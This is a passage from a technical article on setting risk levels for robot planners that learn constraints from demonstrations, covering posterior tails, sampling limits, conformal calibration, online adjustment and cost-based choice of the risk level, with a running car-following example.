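| Quadrotor, two boxes | 24 | 3.23 / 1.6 | 0.46 / 81.1 | 0.19 / 86.6 | 0.14 / 87.2 |
| Quadrotor, tree | 25 | 0.59 / 0.7 | 0.06 / 11.1 | 0.004 / 31.4 | 0 / 37.8 |
| Robot arm | 50 | 1.40 / 0.7 | 0.16 / 57.3 | 0.01 / 70.6 | 0.003 / 73.5 |

The car had to stay below a certain elevation without a map. A buffer of 2.33 standard deviations, which corresponds to a 1% risk at each location, reduced the unsafe states it mistook for safe by a factor of about 40. But the buffer also made the car wrongly treat two thirds of the terrain as forbidden.

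Nearly all of that loss came with the first standard deviation of buffer. Far from any demonstration, a Gaussian process returns to its prior, and the formula that Chou, Wang and Berenson give has a prior mean of zero, which is the boundary between allowed and forbidden. Without a buffer, the agent classifies these places by the sign of the mean, however close to zero it is, but almost any buffer makes the agent treat them all as forbidden. A user who finds $k=1$ too cautious may therefore gain little from $k=0.5$.

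The number of demonstrations does not explain the differences between tasks. Four demonstrations were enough for the cup task, probably because they followed both the inside and the outside of the cup, leaving little of the space unexplored. The arm task had fifty demonstrations and still lost nearly three quarters of its space at the largest buffer.

Even so, the planner still found routes for the car when it required a 90% chance that the whole trajectory was safe. It took three minutes on average, and all five routes that the researchers show satisfied the true constraint. Blocking 66% of the squares of a large grid at random would leave almost no route across it, but the car's allowed areas lay along the demonstrations and so formed connected corridors. Chou, Wang and Berenson note that such plans stay near the data, which may restrict the robot needlessly.

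The false-unsafe rate is therefore a poor measure of paralysis. Better measures are how often the planner finds a route when tested on many start and goal positions, and how much longer its routes are than those planned with the true constraint. Five successful plans are too few to estimate either. They are also weak evidence of safety, since five plans with a 10% risk each would all be safe 59% of the time.

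New demonstrations help most where uncertainty is restricting the planner. The method in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* builds on the same Gaussian process. It chooses each new demonstration's start and goal so that the path should touch the most uncertain point on a plausible constraint boundary. On the hardest of three simulated constraints, the method misclassified 0.4% of states, compared with 5.1% when demonstrations were requested at random. With a simulated quadcopter, the figures were 0.8% and 5.8%. These error rates do not show how much of the space a cautious planner would regain.

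### What the tail of the posterior does to a strict limit

For the car that has to keep its distance, each halving of δ adds less to the required gap than the one before. Going from 10% to 5% adds 1.5 m, while going from 0.1% to 0.05% adds only 0.8 m, which makes very strict settings look attractive.

This favorable trade-off depends on the Normal distribution's thin tail. If the posterior is instead a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same mean and standard deviation, it puts more probability both close to the mean and far out in the tails. This alternative is realistic because it is the standard posterior for an average estimated from four observations whose spread is also unknown.

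| δ or τ | Probability limit, Normal | Probability limit, Student t | CVaR limit, Normal | CVaR limit, Student t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.1 m | 23.8 m | 27.0 m | 26.7 m |
| 5% | 26.6 m | 25.4 m | 28.3 m | 28.9 m |
| 1% | 29.3 m | 30.5 m | 30.7 m | 36.2 m |
| 0.1% | 32.4 m | 43.6 m | 33.5 m | 55.6 m |

At 5%, the Student t posterior allows a slightly shorter gap. At 0.1%, the margin above the average requirement is nearly twice as large, 23.6 m instead of 12.4 m. Halving δ again would add 6.3 m, so each halving now adds more than the last. CVaR is even more sensitive because it averages over the whole tail.

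Since the car cannot hold a gap above 35 m, the choice of distribution also determines whether a plan exists. The strictest achievable risk level is about 0.009% under the Normal posterior and 0.37% under the Student t posterior. A user who sets δ to 0.1% therefore gets a workable plan only under the Normal posterior, and the demonstrations may not be enough to tell which posterior is right. If the planner wrongly assumes a Normal tail and keeps a gap of 32.4 m, the real risk is 0.64%, over six times what the user asked for. At a δ of 5%, the same mistake is harmless because the real risk is 3.3%, which is below the limit.

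Getting the standard deviation wrong has a similar effect. If it is really 5 m instead of 4 m, a plan made with a 5% limit carries a 9.4% risk, about twice the limit. A plan made with a 0.1% limit carries a 0.67% risk, nearly seven times the limit.

Tangri and Calliess looked at how costs vary between runs and found a much larger discrepancy between the Normal estimate and how often the budget was exceeded. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot had to run without exceeding a battery budget that was 6.1 standard deviations above its average use. A Normal distribution would put the chance of exceeding it at around one in a billion, but the robot exceeded it on about one run in 500. In a navigation task, the Normal estimate was about 30,000 times too low.

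A planner can avoid assuming any tail shape by using Cantelli's inequality, but at a 0.1% risk level this would require the car to keep a gap of 146 m. Caution also reduced the reward of the agent that Tangri and Calliess trained with the inequality. They asked that at most 2% of runs exceed the battery budget. Their agent exceeded it on 0.2% of runs and earned 81 points, while an agent trained on a direct count of violations exceeded it on 3% and earned 203 points. Neither result is close to 2%, and a user would have to decide which is worse.

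### What a limited number of samples can show

Most realistic posteriors have no simple formula, so planners work from a finite number of samples. With $N$ samples, the smallest nonzero risk the planner can estimate is $1/N$. If the user sets δ lower than that, the plan has to satisfy every sampled constraint, and lowering δ further changes nothing.

Suppose the car has 100 samples of the required gap. At δ = 0.5%, 0.1% or 0.01%, it keeps the same distance, the largest gap in the sample. Under the Normal posterior, that distance averages 30.0 m, with a standard deviation of 1.7 m across sets of samples. The chance that a new draw from the posterior exceeds the largest of $N$ earlier draws is $1/(N+1)$, whatever the distribution, so the average risk is about 1% at all three settings, which is about 100 times the risk requested at δ = 0.01%.

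Estimates are also unreliable somewhat above $1/N$. If the true risk of a plan is $p$, the share of samples that violate the constraint has a relative standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}} .$$

With 1,000 samples, the relative standard error of the estimated risk is 14% for a risk of 5% and 100% for a risk of 0.1%. Reducing the error to 14% for the 0.1% risk would take about 51,000 samples.

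CVaR has the same problem because it uses only the worst τN samples. Tangri and Calliess prove that, under certain conditions, its relative variance grows in proportion to $1/(\tau N)$. Their samples are runs of a policy, but the same reasoning applies to draws from a posterior. For the car with 1,000 samples, the standard error of the CVaR gap under the Normal posterior is about 0.3 m at τ = 5% and 0.6 m at τ = 1%. Under the Student t posterior, it is roughly 0.9 m at 5% and 3.5 m at 1%, because a single extreme draw can change the average a lot.

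Optimisation makes this worse because the planner looks for the plan that does best on its samples, and that plan may have dangers the samples miss. Chou, Ozay and Berenson warn that planners based on sampled constraints may return a plan that exceeds the risk limit.

The remedy is to check the plan on samples that the planner has not used. *RALES* (2026), which presents a method for controlling physical systems under a CVaR objective, includes a test in which controls computed from 100, 200, 400 and 800 samples were each tried on 10,000 new samples. In every case, fewer than 1% of the new samples violated the constraint, so 100 samples were enough to meet a 1% limit on that problem. Checking a 0.1% limit would require the actual number of violations.

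### Planning as if the constraint were known

At the permissive end, the simplest mistake is to plan with the average constraint, which gives the car a 50% chance of being too close. With five independent constraints, a plan that has a 50% chance of breaking each one has a 97% chance of breaking at least one. Plans often go right up to their limits because doing so earns more reward.

A low error rate on the map does not guarantee a low violation rate, because a planner looking for the shortest path tends to route through any forbidden area wrongly marked as safe that offers a shortcut. Without a buffer, the Gaussian process for the car on hilly ground wrongly marked only 1.74% of states as safe, but some of them were in the middle of the forbidden hills. A neural network trained on the same contact points wrongly marked 15.6% of states as safe and wrongly marked none as forbidden. It also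 gave no estimate of its uncertainty, so a user could not have made it more cautious by changing δ.

Chou, Ozay and Berenson tested an even more optimistic planner, which avoids only what is certainly forbidden and replans whenever it breaks a constraint. In the quadrotor task with the unknown payload, they drew the true constraints at random from those consistent with the demonstration. The optimistic planner broke them an average of 9.1 times per run, and the planner that minimised risk broke them 0.54 times. A third planner, which sampled possible constraints and enforced them until no plan was left, averaged 1.3 violations. Because the true constraints were drawn from the agent's own beliefs, the test favoured the risk-minimising planner, which relies most on those beliefs, but this probably does not account for a seventeenfold difference.

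Being permissive didn't even save effort. In a maze where the quadrotor could sense obstacles up to two metres away, the three planners they compared had these average costs:

| Planner | Control cost |
|---|---|
| Weighs cost against the chance of being safe | 1.28 |
| Explores optimistically | 5.51 |
| Avoids everything possibly forbidden | 6.29 |

The optimistic planner lost time exploring a likely dead end, and the most cautious one took a long detour. In a test with a robot arm, an optimistic planner moved its joints 143 radians in total to reach the goal, while the planner that used its posterior moved them 8. These results are compatible with the rule that a looser limit never lowers the best predicted reward, because the optimistic planners did not predict the obstacles they ran into.

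A permissive agent can also fail at its task. In one comparison by Enwerem and colleagues, the simulated arm inserted its box with tail fractions of 10% and below but failed with 50%. A planner that used only the posterior mean also failed. It is labelled "chance-constrained" with δ = 0.05, but δ in its formula is an allowed shortfall in the safety margin, not a 5% risk. Its objective also lacked the CVaR term, so its failure can't be attributed entirely to the missing safety limit.

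### Stress tests for both ends

A user can test how far to trust a setting by changing its assumptions one at a time and checking whether the plan changes. The table shows this test for the car at permissive, moderate and strict risk levels.

| Change | δ = 50% | δ = 5% | δ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 m | 26.6 m | 32.4 m |
| Average requirement 1 m higher | 21.0 m | 27.6 m | 33.4 m |
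| Standard deviation of 5 m | 20.0 m | 28.2 m | 35.5 m (no plan) |
| Student t posterior | 20.0 m | 25.4 m | 43.6 m (no plan) |
| Only 100 samples | 20.0 ± 0.5 m | 26.4 ± 0.8 m | 30.0 ± 1.7 m |

At a 5% risk level, none of the four changes moves the gap by more than 1.6 m. At 0.1%, two of them leave the car without a plan, and working from samples makes the car less cautious than it should be. The demonstrations therefore do not support a claim of 0.1% risk, even though the planner accepts that setting and returns a precise answer.

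The permissive column hardly changes because, at 50%, the plan depends only on the middle of the posterior, however uncertain the agent is. This doesn't make the plan safe, because large violations become more likely as uncertainty grows. A car that keeps 20 m falls short by more than 10 m about 0.6% of the time under the original posterior, and 2.3% of the time when the standard deviation is 5 m. At this end, the user should hold the plan fixed and recalculate how often and how badly it could break the constraint.

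The prior needs its own test, because the posterior stays close to it wherever the demonstrations provide little or no evidence. In the earlier example with three routes, five demonstrations raised the probability that the 5-point route was forbidden from 50% to only 52%. Starting from 5%, the same demonstrations would raise it to 5.5%. With δ at 10%, the agent may use that route if its prior was 5%, but not if it was 50%. If a reasonable change of prior changes whether the agent may use a route, adjusting δ is not a solution. The user needs a demonstration that bears on that route, or a person who can say whether it is allowed.

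When an agent chooses between distinct routes, its plan can also stay the same under every small change and then switch completely under a larger one, so it helps to increase each change until the plan switches and record its size. It also helps to check the plans at the two ends of the curve, which are the safest plan and the one that ignores the constraint. If the safest plan's risk is only slightly below δ, a small error in the posterior could leave the agent with no plan. If the chosen plan is the same as the one that ignores the constraint, any safety comes from the task rather than the risk setting.

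## Calibrating the setting against real violation rates

A risk level of 5% limits the violation probability that the agent calculates from its own posterior. The actual violation rate can be much higher or lower. To find out which, a user needs evidence that the agent did not use to form that posterior.

### One road and many roads

On any one road, the car's violation rate drops from 100% to zero in a single step as δ falls, so no setting gives a violation rate of 5%. If the true required gap is 27 m, the drop happens at a δ of about 4%.

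Randomness in the world smooths this step but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the car aims for the 26.6 m gap that a 5% limit requires, but its actual gap varies from trip to trip with a standard deviation of 1 m. It will be too close on 66% of trips if the requirement is 27 m, on 6% if it is 25 m, and on almost none if it is 22 m. The average over many roads is 5.5%, near the risk level, but the rate on a single road can be far from it.

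A large fleet does not help with calibration if all the cars share one posterior. At a 5% risk level, an average of 50 out of 1,000 cars on the same road would be too close, but if each car holds its gap exactly, either all of them are too close or none are.

A posterior is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies over many cases. For example, about 5% of the plans it gives a 5% chance of a violation should break the true constraint. A user who works in a single environment never sees this average, and may care more about how bad the unlucky case would be.

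### What 70% confidence says about violations

Subramanian and colleagues take violation rates as confirmation of the confidence level, citing rates below 30% at 70% confidence and below 20% at 80%.

A confidence level should limit the average violation rate, but it doesn't determine the exact rate. With 70% confidence, the learned constraint should be at least as strict as the true one in 70% of cases. In those cases, an agent that obeys the learned constraint never breaks the true one. In the other 30%, it may break the true constraint on every run, some runs or none, so the violation rate averaged over many constraints should be at most 30%.

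Each robot in the experiments had only one true constraint, always in the same place. A violation rate of 25% could mean that the learned limit was slightly too loose, or that it was strict enough and random noise pushed the robot across it. A direct test would vary the true constraint, learn a limit each time, and count how often that limit was strict enough. With 100 different constraints, the count should be about 70, with a standard error of nearly five.

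Training does not establish this coverage either. The likelihood depends on the Beta distribution only through φ*, the cautious estimate of a trajectory's feasibility. Suppose the network at 90% confidence outputs a Beta distribution with $a=5$ and $b=1$ for a trajectory, whose 10% quantile is 0.63. At 50% confidence it could output $a=1.5$ and $b=1$, whose median is also 0.63. Both fit the demonstrations equally well, so the fit cannot show whether 0.63 is a 90% or a 50% confidence bound.

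Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that "there is still no way to guarantee" that the policy will not violate the true constraints. To measure calibration error, they simulated 500 trajectories, half of them feasible, sorted them into five groups by the network's predicted probability, and compared the network's confidence in each group with how often it was right. The average discrepancy was smaller than that of an older method, VICRL, on four robots and similar on Biased Pendulum.

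This is useful evidence about the network, but the result depends on the even split between feasible and infeasible trajectories. Suppose that with this split, 80% of the trajectories scored at 80% are feasible. If a reward-seeking policy proposes nine infeasible trajectories for every feasible one, and the network scores each kind as before, only 31% of those scored at 80% will be feasible. Calibration error is also low when estimates are right on average, whereas an estimate made at 70% confidence should be too low 70% of the time.

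### The plan-and-test loop

Lefringhausen and colleagues avoid relying on the planner's own estimate of risk by testing each finished plan on new samples from the posterior.

1. Draw samples from the posterior. Each one fixes everything the agent is unsure about, including the system's unknown parameters, its current state and future noise.
2. Using a training set of samples, find the plan with the best weighted combination of average cost and CVaR.
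3. Simulate the plan on $K$ fresh samples and count the violations, $V$.
4. Calculate an upper bound $b$ on the plan's posterior violation probability from $V$ and $K$.
5. Certify the plan if $b\le\delta$. Stop if $b$ is also close to δ, since a much lower bound suggests that the plan is more cautious than necessary.
6. Otherwise, use the power law fitted to earlier attempts to choose a new weight for CVaR, draw a new test set, and return to the second step.

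The bound in the fourth step is exact in the sense that it uses the binomial distribution instead of a Normal approximation. It solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{V}\binom{K}{i}\,b^{\,i}(1-b)^{K-i}=\beta .$$

The left-hand side is the chance of seeing $V$ violations or fewer if the true probability is $b$. Lefringhausen and colleagues set β, the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, to 0.1%.

Even with fresh samples, repeated testing can let a bad plan through. If each bad plan had a 5% chance of passing its test, there would be a 34% chance that at least one of eight bad plans passed. Lefringhausen and colleagues allow at most eight attempts and divide β by eight, so the chance that any of the bounds is wrong stays below 0.1%.

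Correcting for eight tests only slightly lowers the number of violations each test allows. With 5,000 test samples and a 5% limit, a single test would allow about 203 violations, and each of eight tests allows about 195. In both cases, the plan's estimated risk has to be about 4% or lower to pass.

If no plan has passed when three attempts remain, the loop raises the weight towards its maximum, where only CVaR counts. It returns the passing plan with the lowest average cost. If none passes, it returns the plan with the smallest bound, along with a warning.

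### The vertical-farm trial

Lefringhausen and colleagues tested the loop on a simulated vertical farm growing tomatoes. The planner sets the temperature, water, light and carbon dioxide for the last 25 days before harvest to minimise cost while yielding at least 8 kg per square metre. Six properties of the crop are uncertain, and the planner receives only noisy measurements of the crop's biomass. The risk level for missing the target was 5%.

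In each of 200 runs, the researchers drew the crop's true properties from the planner's prior. They compared the loop with three other planners, one of which had access to those properties and all future noise.

| Planner | Runs with a plan | Missed the target | Median cost relative to perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-and-test loop | 155 of 200 | 0 of 155 | 1.24 |
| Same loop, without the measurements | 0 of 200 | – | – |
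| Best estimate, ignoring uncertainty | 191 of 200 | 119 of 191 (62.3%) | 1.00 |
| Perfect knowledge | 192 of 200 | – | 1 |

None of the 155 certified plans missed the target, so the 95% upper bound on their true failure rate is 1.9%. Their planning cost was 24% higher than that of plans made with perfect knowledge. In the other 45 runs, the loop could not certify a plan. Eight of those may have had no solution, since even the planner with perfect knowledge found none. For the rest, Lefringhausen and colleagues suggest that too much uncertainty remained. They regard this refusal as intended, because the operator can then lower the target before committing to a plan.

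The trial is better evidence that the planner is cautious than that its certified bounds are calibrated. The median bound was 4.0%, which corresponds to about 150 violations in 5,000 test samples, or 3%. If each plan had a 3% risk, we would expect about five failures among 155 plans, and the chance of seeing none, as the trial did, would be about 1%. The result may be luck, or the planner may have overestimated its uncertainty. Either way, it doesn't show that plans certified at 4% fail about 4% of the time.

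For the planner that accounted for uncertainty, replanning every five days reduced the extra cost from 24% to 14%, because new measurements narrowed the uncertainty. That planner still met the target in all 155 runs, although the guarantee covers each plan separately and not the whole sequence. Replanning barely helped the planner that ignored uncertainty. It missed the target in 113 of the 155 runs, in some cases because it detected too late that the crop had fallen behind.

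In this trial, the constraint is known and the dynamics are uncertain, whereas with inferred constraints it is usually the reverse. The same loop works in both cases, because it requires only posterior samples and a way to check whether a plan fails on each one. In the car example, each sample would be a possible required gap. With 5,000 test samples, a gap of 26.6 m would almost certainly fail the test for a 5% limit, and a gap of about 27.1 m would have an even chance of passing. With 50,000 samples, a gap of 26.7 m would have an even chance.

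The evidence that the posterior is right on the farm does not apply to the car. The farm's prior was correct by construction, and measurements kept correcting the planner's estimate of the crop. A car that has inferred too short a gap may drive for months without any sign of the mistake, and drawing more posterior samples would only measure its mistaken belief more precisely.

### How many clean runs are enough

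Real runs can test the belief itself. If a plan violates the constraint with probability $p$ on each independent run, the chance of no violations in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on $p$:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the bound of Lefringhausen and colleagues, with $V=0$ and β at 5%, a user needs about 3,000 runs without a violation to show that the violation rate is below 0.1%. Each violation during the test raises the number of runs required.

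| Rate to rule out | No violations | One violation | Two violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 runs | 93 runs | 124 runs |
| 1% | 299 runs | 473 runs | 628 runs |
| 0.1% | 2,995 runs | about 4,740 runs | about 6,290 runs |

The user has to fix the number of runs beforehand, because testing until the results look good enough creates the same problem as testing many plans.

A system that meets the limit can easily fail a test this short. If its true violation rate is 0.05%, half the permitted rate, the chance of 3,000 runs without a violation is only 22%. To have a 90% chance of passing, the system would need a true rate of about 0.0035%, so a user who expects a rate only slightly below the limit should plan a longer test.

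As in the simulated sweeps, repeated trips on one road count as one observation of the required gap. To support a claim about new roads, the user would need to test on about 3,000 of them.

### Choosing the setting from real outcomes

A user can choose the setting from past outcomes instead of testing one chosen in advance. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for doing this that works even if the agent's posterior is badly wrong.

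Suppose engineers have measured the required gap on $n$ roads. On each road, the car's own posterior has a mean and a standard deviation, and the car adds a buffer of $k$ standard deviations. Let $V(k)$ be the number of roads on which that buffer would have been too short. The rule picks the smallest $k$ for which

$$\frac{V(k)+1}{n+1}\le\delta .$$

The added 1 counts the next, unseen road as a violation. With 99 measured roads and δ at 5%, the buffer may be too short on at most four of them. Even if it is also too short on the next road, that makes at most five violations in 100 roads. If the new road comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 100, so the chance that it is a violation is at most 5%.

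If the car's posteriors are right, $k$ comes out near 1.645. If the true requirements have a standard deviation of 5 m instead of the 4 m the car assumes, $k$ comes out near 2.06 and the gap rises from 26.6 m to 28.2 m. The larger buffer compensates for the car's overconfidence but does not correct it.

The general version controls the average of any bounded loss that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. Angelopoulos and colleagues used it to limit the share of each polyp that a medical image model missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a 10% target, the average share missed was 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

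The rule needs at least 19 roads for a 5% limit and 999 for a 0.1% limit. With fewer, it uses the most cautious setting. These numbers are lower than the 59 and 2,995 clean runs in the table because the guarantee is weaker: it holds only on average over both the calibration data and the new case, as does the guarantee in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026). A particular set of calibration roads can still give a buffer whose true violation rate is above the limit. With 99 roads and a 5% limit, that rate averages 5%, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, and has a 44% chance of exceeding 5%.

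Lee, Han and Chung (2026), in *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, use a stronger version that holds with a chosen confidence for the calibration data collected. They raise the quantile by $\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)/(2n)}$. This correction must be smaller than δ, so with β at 5% the method needs 600 samples for a 5% limit and about 1.5 million for a 0.1% limit. An exact binomial calculation for a single cut-off would need only 59 and 2,995 samples for the same limits.

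Their simulated car is given the safe distance but not how the car in front will accelerate. The user requires it to stay safe over a short horizon with a chosen probability, for at least 85% of calibration sets. The method met that probability in 99.97% of 10,000 trials, so it was much more cautious than requested. Its upper limit on acceleration was still 5.90 m/s² higher on average than a worst-case planner's. The guarantee assumes that the leading car's acceleration at each step is independent of its acceleration at the previous step, which isn't true of real braking.

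### When the planner changes its own data

The rule of Angelopoulos and colleagues requires that a more cautious setting never turn a safe case into a violation. Keeping a longer gap meets this requirement, but choosing between routes may not. In the earlier two-door example, tightening the limit sent the robot to the farther door, which was the one actually off limits. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this requirement the loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. One fix is to count a case as a violation at a given setting if a violation would occur at that setting or any stricter one.

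Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, found this fix overly cautious in a test on medical question answering. They start from the safest setting, loosen it gradually, and stop just before the estimated average loss becomes too high. Their guarantee includes an extra term that grows with how much the chosen setting would change if one calibration case were replaced. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) also bases its guarantee on this kind of stability.

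Another difficulty is that a new policy visits situations that were rare in the old data. Prinster and colleagues handle this by limiting how much more often the new policy may take an action than a known safe policy does. If $\pi_0$ is the safe policy and $\pi_1$ the new one, the agent uses

$$\pi(a)\propto\min\big(\pi_1(a),\;c\,\pi_0(a)\big).$$

Suppose the safe policy overtakes 10% of the time and the new policy 80%, and that 20% of overtakes break the constraint. The safe policy then violates the constraint 2% of the time, and the new one 16%. To meet a 5% limit, the agent can overtake at most 25% of the time, which corresponds to a $c$ of two thirds. The method estimates the violation rate by giving more weight to the overtakes in the safe policy's record, so it doesn't need a trial of the new policy. But the estimate is unreliable if the record contains only a few overtakes, so the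 method adds a margin.

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on an artificial problem modelled on designing biological sequences. Without a limit, more than 80% of the proposed sequences soon broke the constraint. The method controlled the violation rate, and limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the agent wasted fewer trials. A limit of 60% may be reasonable when a violation results in one failed simulation, but it would be too high to be useful for an agent driving a car.

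Choosing the best of many plans can also invalidate a guarantee that holds for each plan separately, because the planner tends to choose a plan whose risk it has underestimated. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) calibrates its motion predictions on complete trajectories, but notes that the guarantee does not hold simultaneously for every candidate the planner examines. Applying the guarantee to the chosen plan requires assuming that this plan resembles the calibration cases.

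Some recent methods calibrate on violations alone. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses trajectories in which a robot spilled a bottle to set the threshold for switching to a backup controller. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) calibrates a learned constraint on images that show a violation. These methods control the share of violations that the agent fails to recognise, not the violation rate. If a robot without a backup spills on 20% of runs and the backup prevents 95% of those spills, the robot with the backup will spill on 1% of runs. Calibrating to a 5% miss rate takes at least 19 recorded spills, and this calibration does not limit how often the backup interrupts a safe run.

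### Adjusting the setting during use

When outcomes arrive continually, the agent can adjust its setting after each one. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, use a simple update. For the car, with $\ell_t=1$ after a trip that was too close and 0 otherwise, it becomes

$$g_{t+1}=g_t+\eta(\ell_t-\delta),$$

where η is the step size. With η at 2 m and δ at 5%, a violation lengthens the gap by 1.9 m and a clean trip shortens it by 0.1 m.

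The method makes no assumption about how outcomes arise, but it does need a setting that is known to be safe. If a gap of 35 m is always long enough and the car starts at 26.6 m, its average violation rate after $t$ trips is at most

$$\delta+\frac{(35-26.6)/\eta+1}{t}.$$

That is 10.2% after 100 trips and 5.5% after 1,000, so the guarantee says little about the first few weeks.

On a road that requires a 27 m gap, this update produces the 5% violation rate that no fixed setting could. The car shortens its gap a little after every trip without a violation until it is too close, then lengthens it sharply and starts again. After the first few trips, it breaks the constraint exactly once in every 20 trips, although it could have avoided every violation by keeping a 27 m gap. Where violations are harmful, it would be better to stop shortening the gap once the car has found a distance that works,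 even though its violation rate would then be below the target.

The update is more attractive in manufacturing, where a failed grasp does little harm. In 1,000 simulations, Lekeufack and colleagues used it to control the speed of a conveyor belt with a target of at most 5% failed grasps. It performed as well as a controller that knew the best speed for that target.

Another test of the update used a robot crossing a busy plaza in a recorded scene. The risk setting was the weight the robot placed on keeping away from people.

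| Planner | Step size | Time to cross | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | – | 8.6 s | yes |
| Online adjustment | 50 | 20.0 s | yes |
| Online adjustment | 100 | 17.4 s | no |
| Online adjustment | 1,000 | 16.2 s | no |
| Always cautious | – | never arrived | no |

With the smallest step size, the robot reacted too slowly and hit someone. The table covers a single scene, so it illustrates the effect of the step size but is not enough to estimate a collision rate. The target in this test was an average distance of two metres from the nearest person, which a robot can meet while occasionally coming much too close.

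The method in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) also becomes more cautious in response to early violations. Its guarantee limits how often a learned safety score falls below a threshold, so it limits real violations only as far as the score is accurate. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) points out that the standard update depends on whether a violation occurred but not on how serious it was, and proposes an update that accounts for both. With this update, the car would lengthen its gap less after being 10 cm too close than after being 10 m too close.

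An agent can make these adjustments in training instead. In *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024) compare the actual cost of each training episode with a budget, then tighten the threshold on the agent's CVaR if the cost was too high and loosen it if the cost was low. The violations then happen before deployment, which is preferable if the training environment is realistic and nobody can get hurt in it.

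### Where calibration breaks down

Suppose the car's prior puts the average required gap at 20 m, but the true average is 22 m. At a gap of 26.6 m, the car would violate the requirement on 12.6% of roads, but a test on its own posterior samples would still give 5%. Only real outcomes can reveal the error. On 60 measured roads, the car would be too close on an average of seven or eight, rather than the expected three. If the true rate were 5%, the probability of eight or more violations would be only about 1%.

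All the methods that use real outcomes depend on someone noticing violations. If a monitor misses half of them, a controller that holds the recorded rate at 5% allows a true rate of 10%, and 3,000 runs with no recorded violations support an upper limit no lower than 0.2% on the true rate. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) compensates for violations that its limits fail to catch by lowering its target from δ to $(\delta-\epsilon)/(1-\epsilon)$, where ε is the chance of such a miss. With δ at 5% and ε at 1%, the target becomes about 4%.

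That correction requires an estimate of ε, which a user can get by having people review a random sample of runs, including runs that raised no alarm. If 300 such runs contain no violations, the rate of hidden violations in runs of this kind is probably below 1%. The reviewers should not rely on the agent's learned constraint, because an agent that has inferred too short a gap would label its own violations as safe.

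Conformal guarantees average over the conditions in the calibration data, so the violation rate can change when those conditions do. Suppose 90% of the calibration trips were on dry roads and 10% on wet ones, and the car was too close on 0.5% of the dry trips and 45.5% of the wet ones. The overall rate is the requested 5%. In a winter when 40% of trips are on wet roads, the overall rate would rise to 18.5% with no change to the car. Prinster and colleagues warn that their method may need recalibration when conditions shift. Calibrating wet and dry roads separately would fix this example, but each would need enough data of its own. Online adjustment would also respond, but only after the extra violations had begun.

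Real demonstrators may break the constraint themselves, and under a strict likelihood one bad demonstration rules out the true constraint. If the required gap is 27 m and one driver kept 24 m, every requirement above 24 m gets a probability of zero. The car can then keep a 24 m gap and be too close on every trip, even though its estimated risk is zero. Lowering the risk level δ has no effect, because the posterior no longer contains the true constraint.

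More demonstrations make this worse. If each demonstration has a 5% chance of breaking the rule, a set of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one violation. A likelihood that allows for occasional mistakes keeps the true constraint in the posterior, but the user then has to estimate how often demonstrators make mistakes. Checking the inferred limit against more drivers from the same group would not reveal the error, because a limit that is too loose permits nearly everything they do. The user would need an independent measurement of the required gap, such as a braking test.

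## Deciding who sets the level and on what grounds

A user can measure how often an agent breaks its constraint at a given setting, but can't tell from this what rate is acceptable. That depends on how much harm a violation does, how much reward is lost to extra caution, and who bears the harm and the loss.

### Deriving the level from costs

Suppose each metre of gap costs the car one point, and each trip on which it is too close costs $K$ points. At a gap of $g$ metres, the expected total cost is

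$$g+K\Big[1-\Phi\Big(\frac{g-20}{4}\Big)\Big],$$

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard Normal quantity is below $z$. Let $z$ be the number of standard deviations by which the gap exceeds 20 m. A slightly longer gap costs one point per metre and saves $K$ times the posterior density at that gap, which is φ(z)/4. At the best gap, the two are equal:

$$\frac{K}{4}\,\varphi(z)=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad z=\sqrt{2\ln\frac{K}{4\sqrt{2\pi}}} .$$

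With $K$ at 100 points, $z$ is 2.145, so the best gap is 28.6 m and the best δ, the chance of being too close, is 1.6%. With $K$ at 1,000 points, $z$ is 3.034, the gap is 32.1 m and δ is about 0.12%.

| Cost of a violation | Best gap | Best δ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 27.2 m | 3.7% |
| 100 points | 28.6 m | 1.6% |
| 200 points | 29.8 m | 0.7% |
| 1,000 points | 32.1 m | 0.12% |
| 10,000 points | 34.9 m | 0.01% |

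Above about 11,300 points, the car keeps its maximum gap of 35 m, and a higher cost changes nothing.

A rough estimate of the harm from a violation is enough here. If a violation does 100 points of harm but the user plans with 50, the expected total loss rises by only 0.6 points. Planning with 200 raises it by 0.3 points, so overestimating the harm is better than underestimating it.

The right δ changes with the posterior, even when the cost of a violation stays the same. If more demonstrations halved the standard deviation to 2 m, the best gap for a violation cost of 100 points would be 24.9 m and the best δ would fall to 0.7%, because each extra metre would reduce the risk more. Under the Student t posterior used earlier, the best gap would be 26.9 m, with a δ of 2.9%. A user who chooses δ based on the cost of a violation should write down that cost and recalculate δ whenever the posterior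 changes.

A fixed δ is exactly right in one case, when the harm grows by $c$ points for every metre by which the car is too close. An extra metre of gap then saves $c$ points whenever the car is too close and nothing otherwise, so the best gap is where $c\,\delta=1$. At 20 points per metre, δ is 5% whatever the shape of the posterior, as long as the car can hold the required gap.

### Harms that people refuse to price

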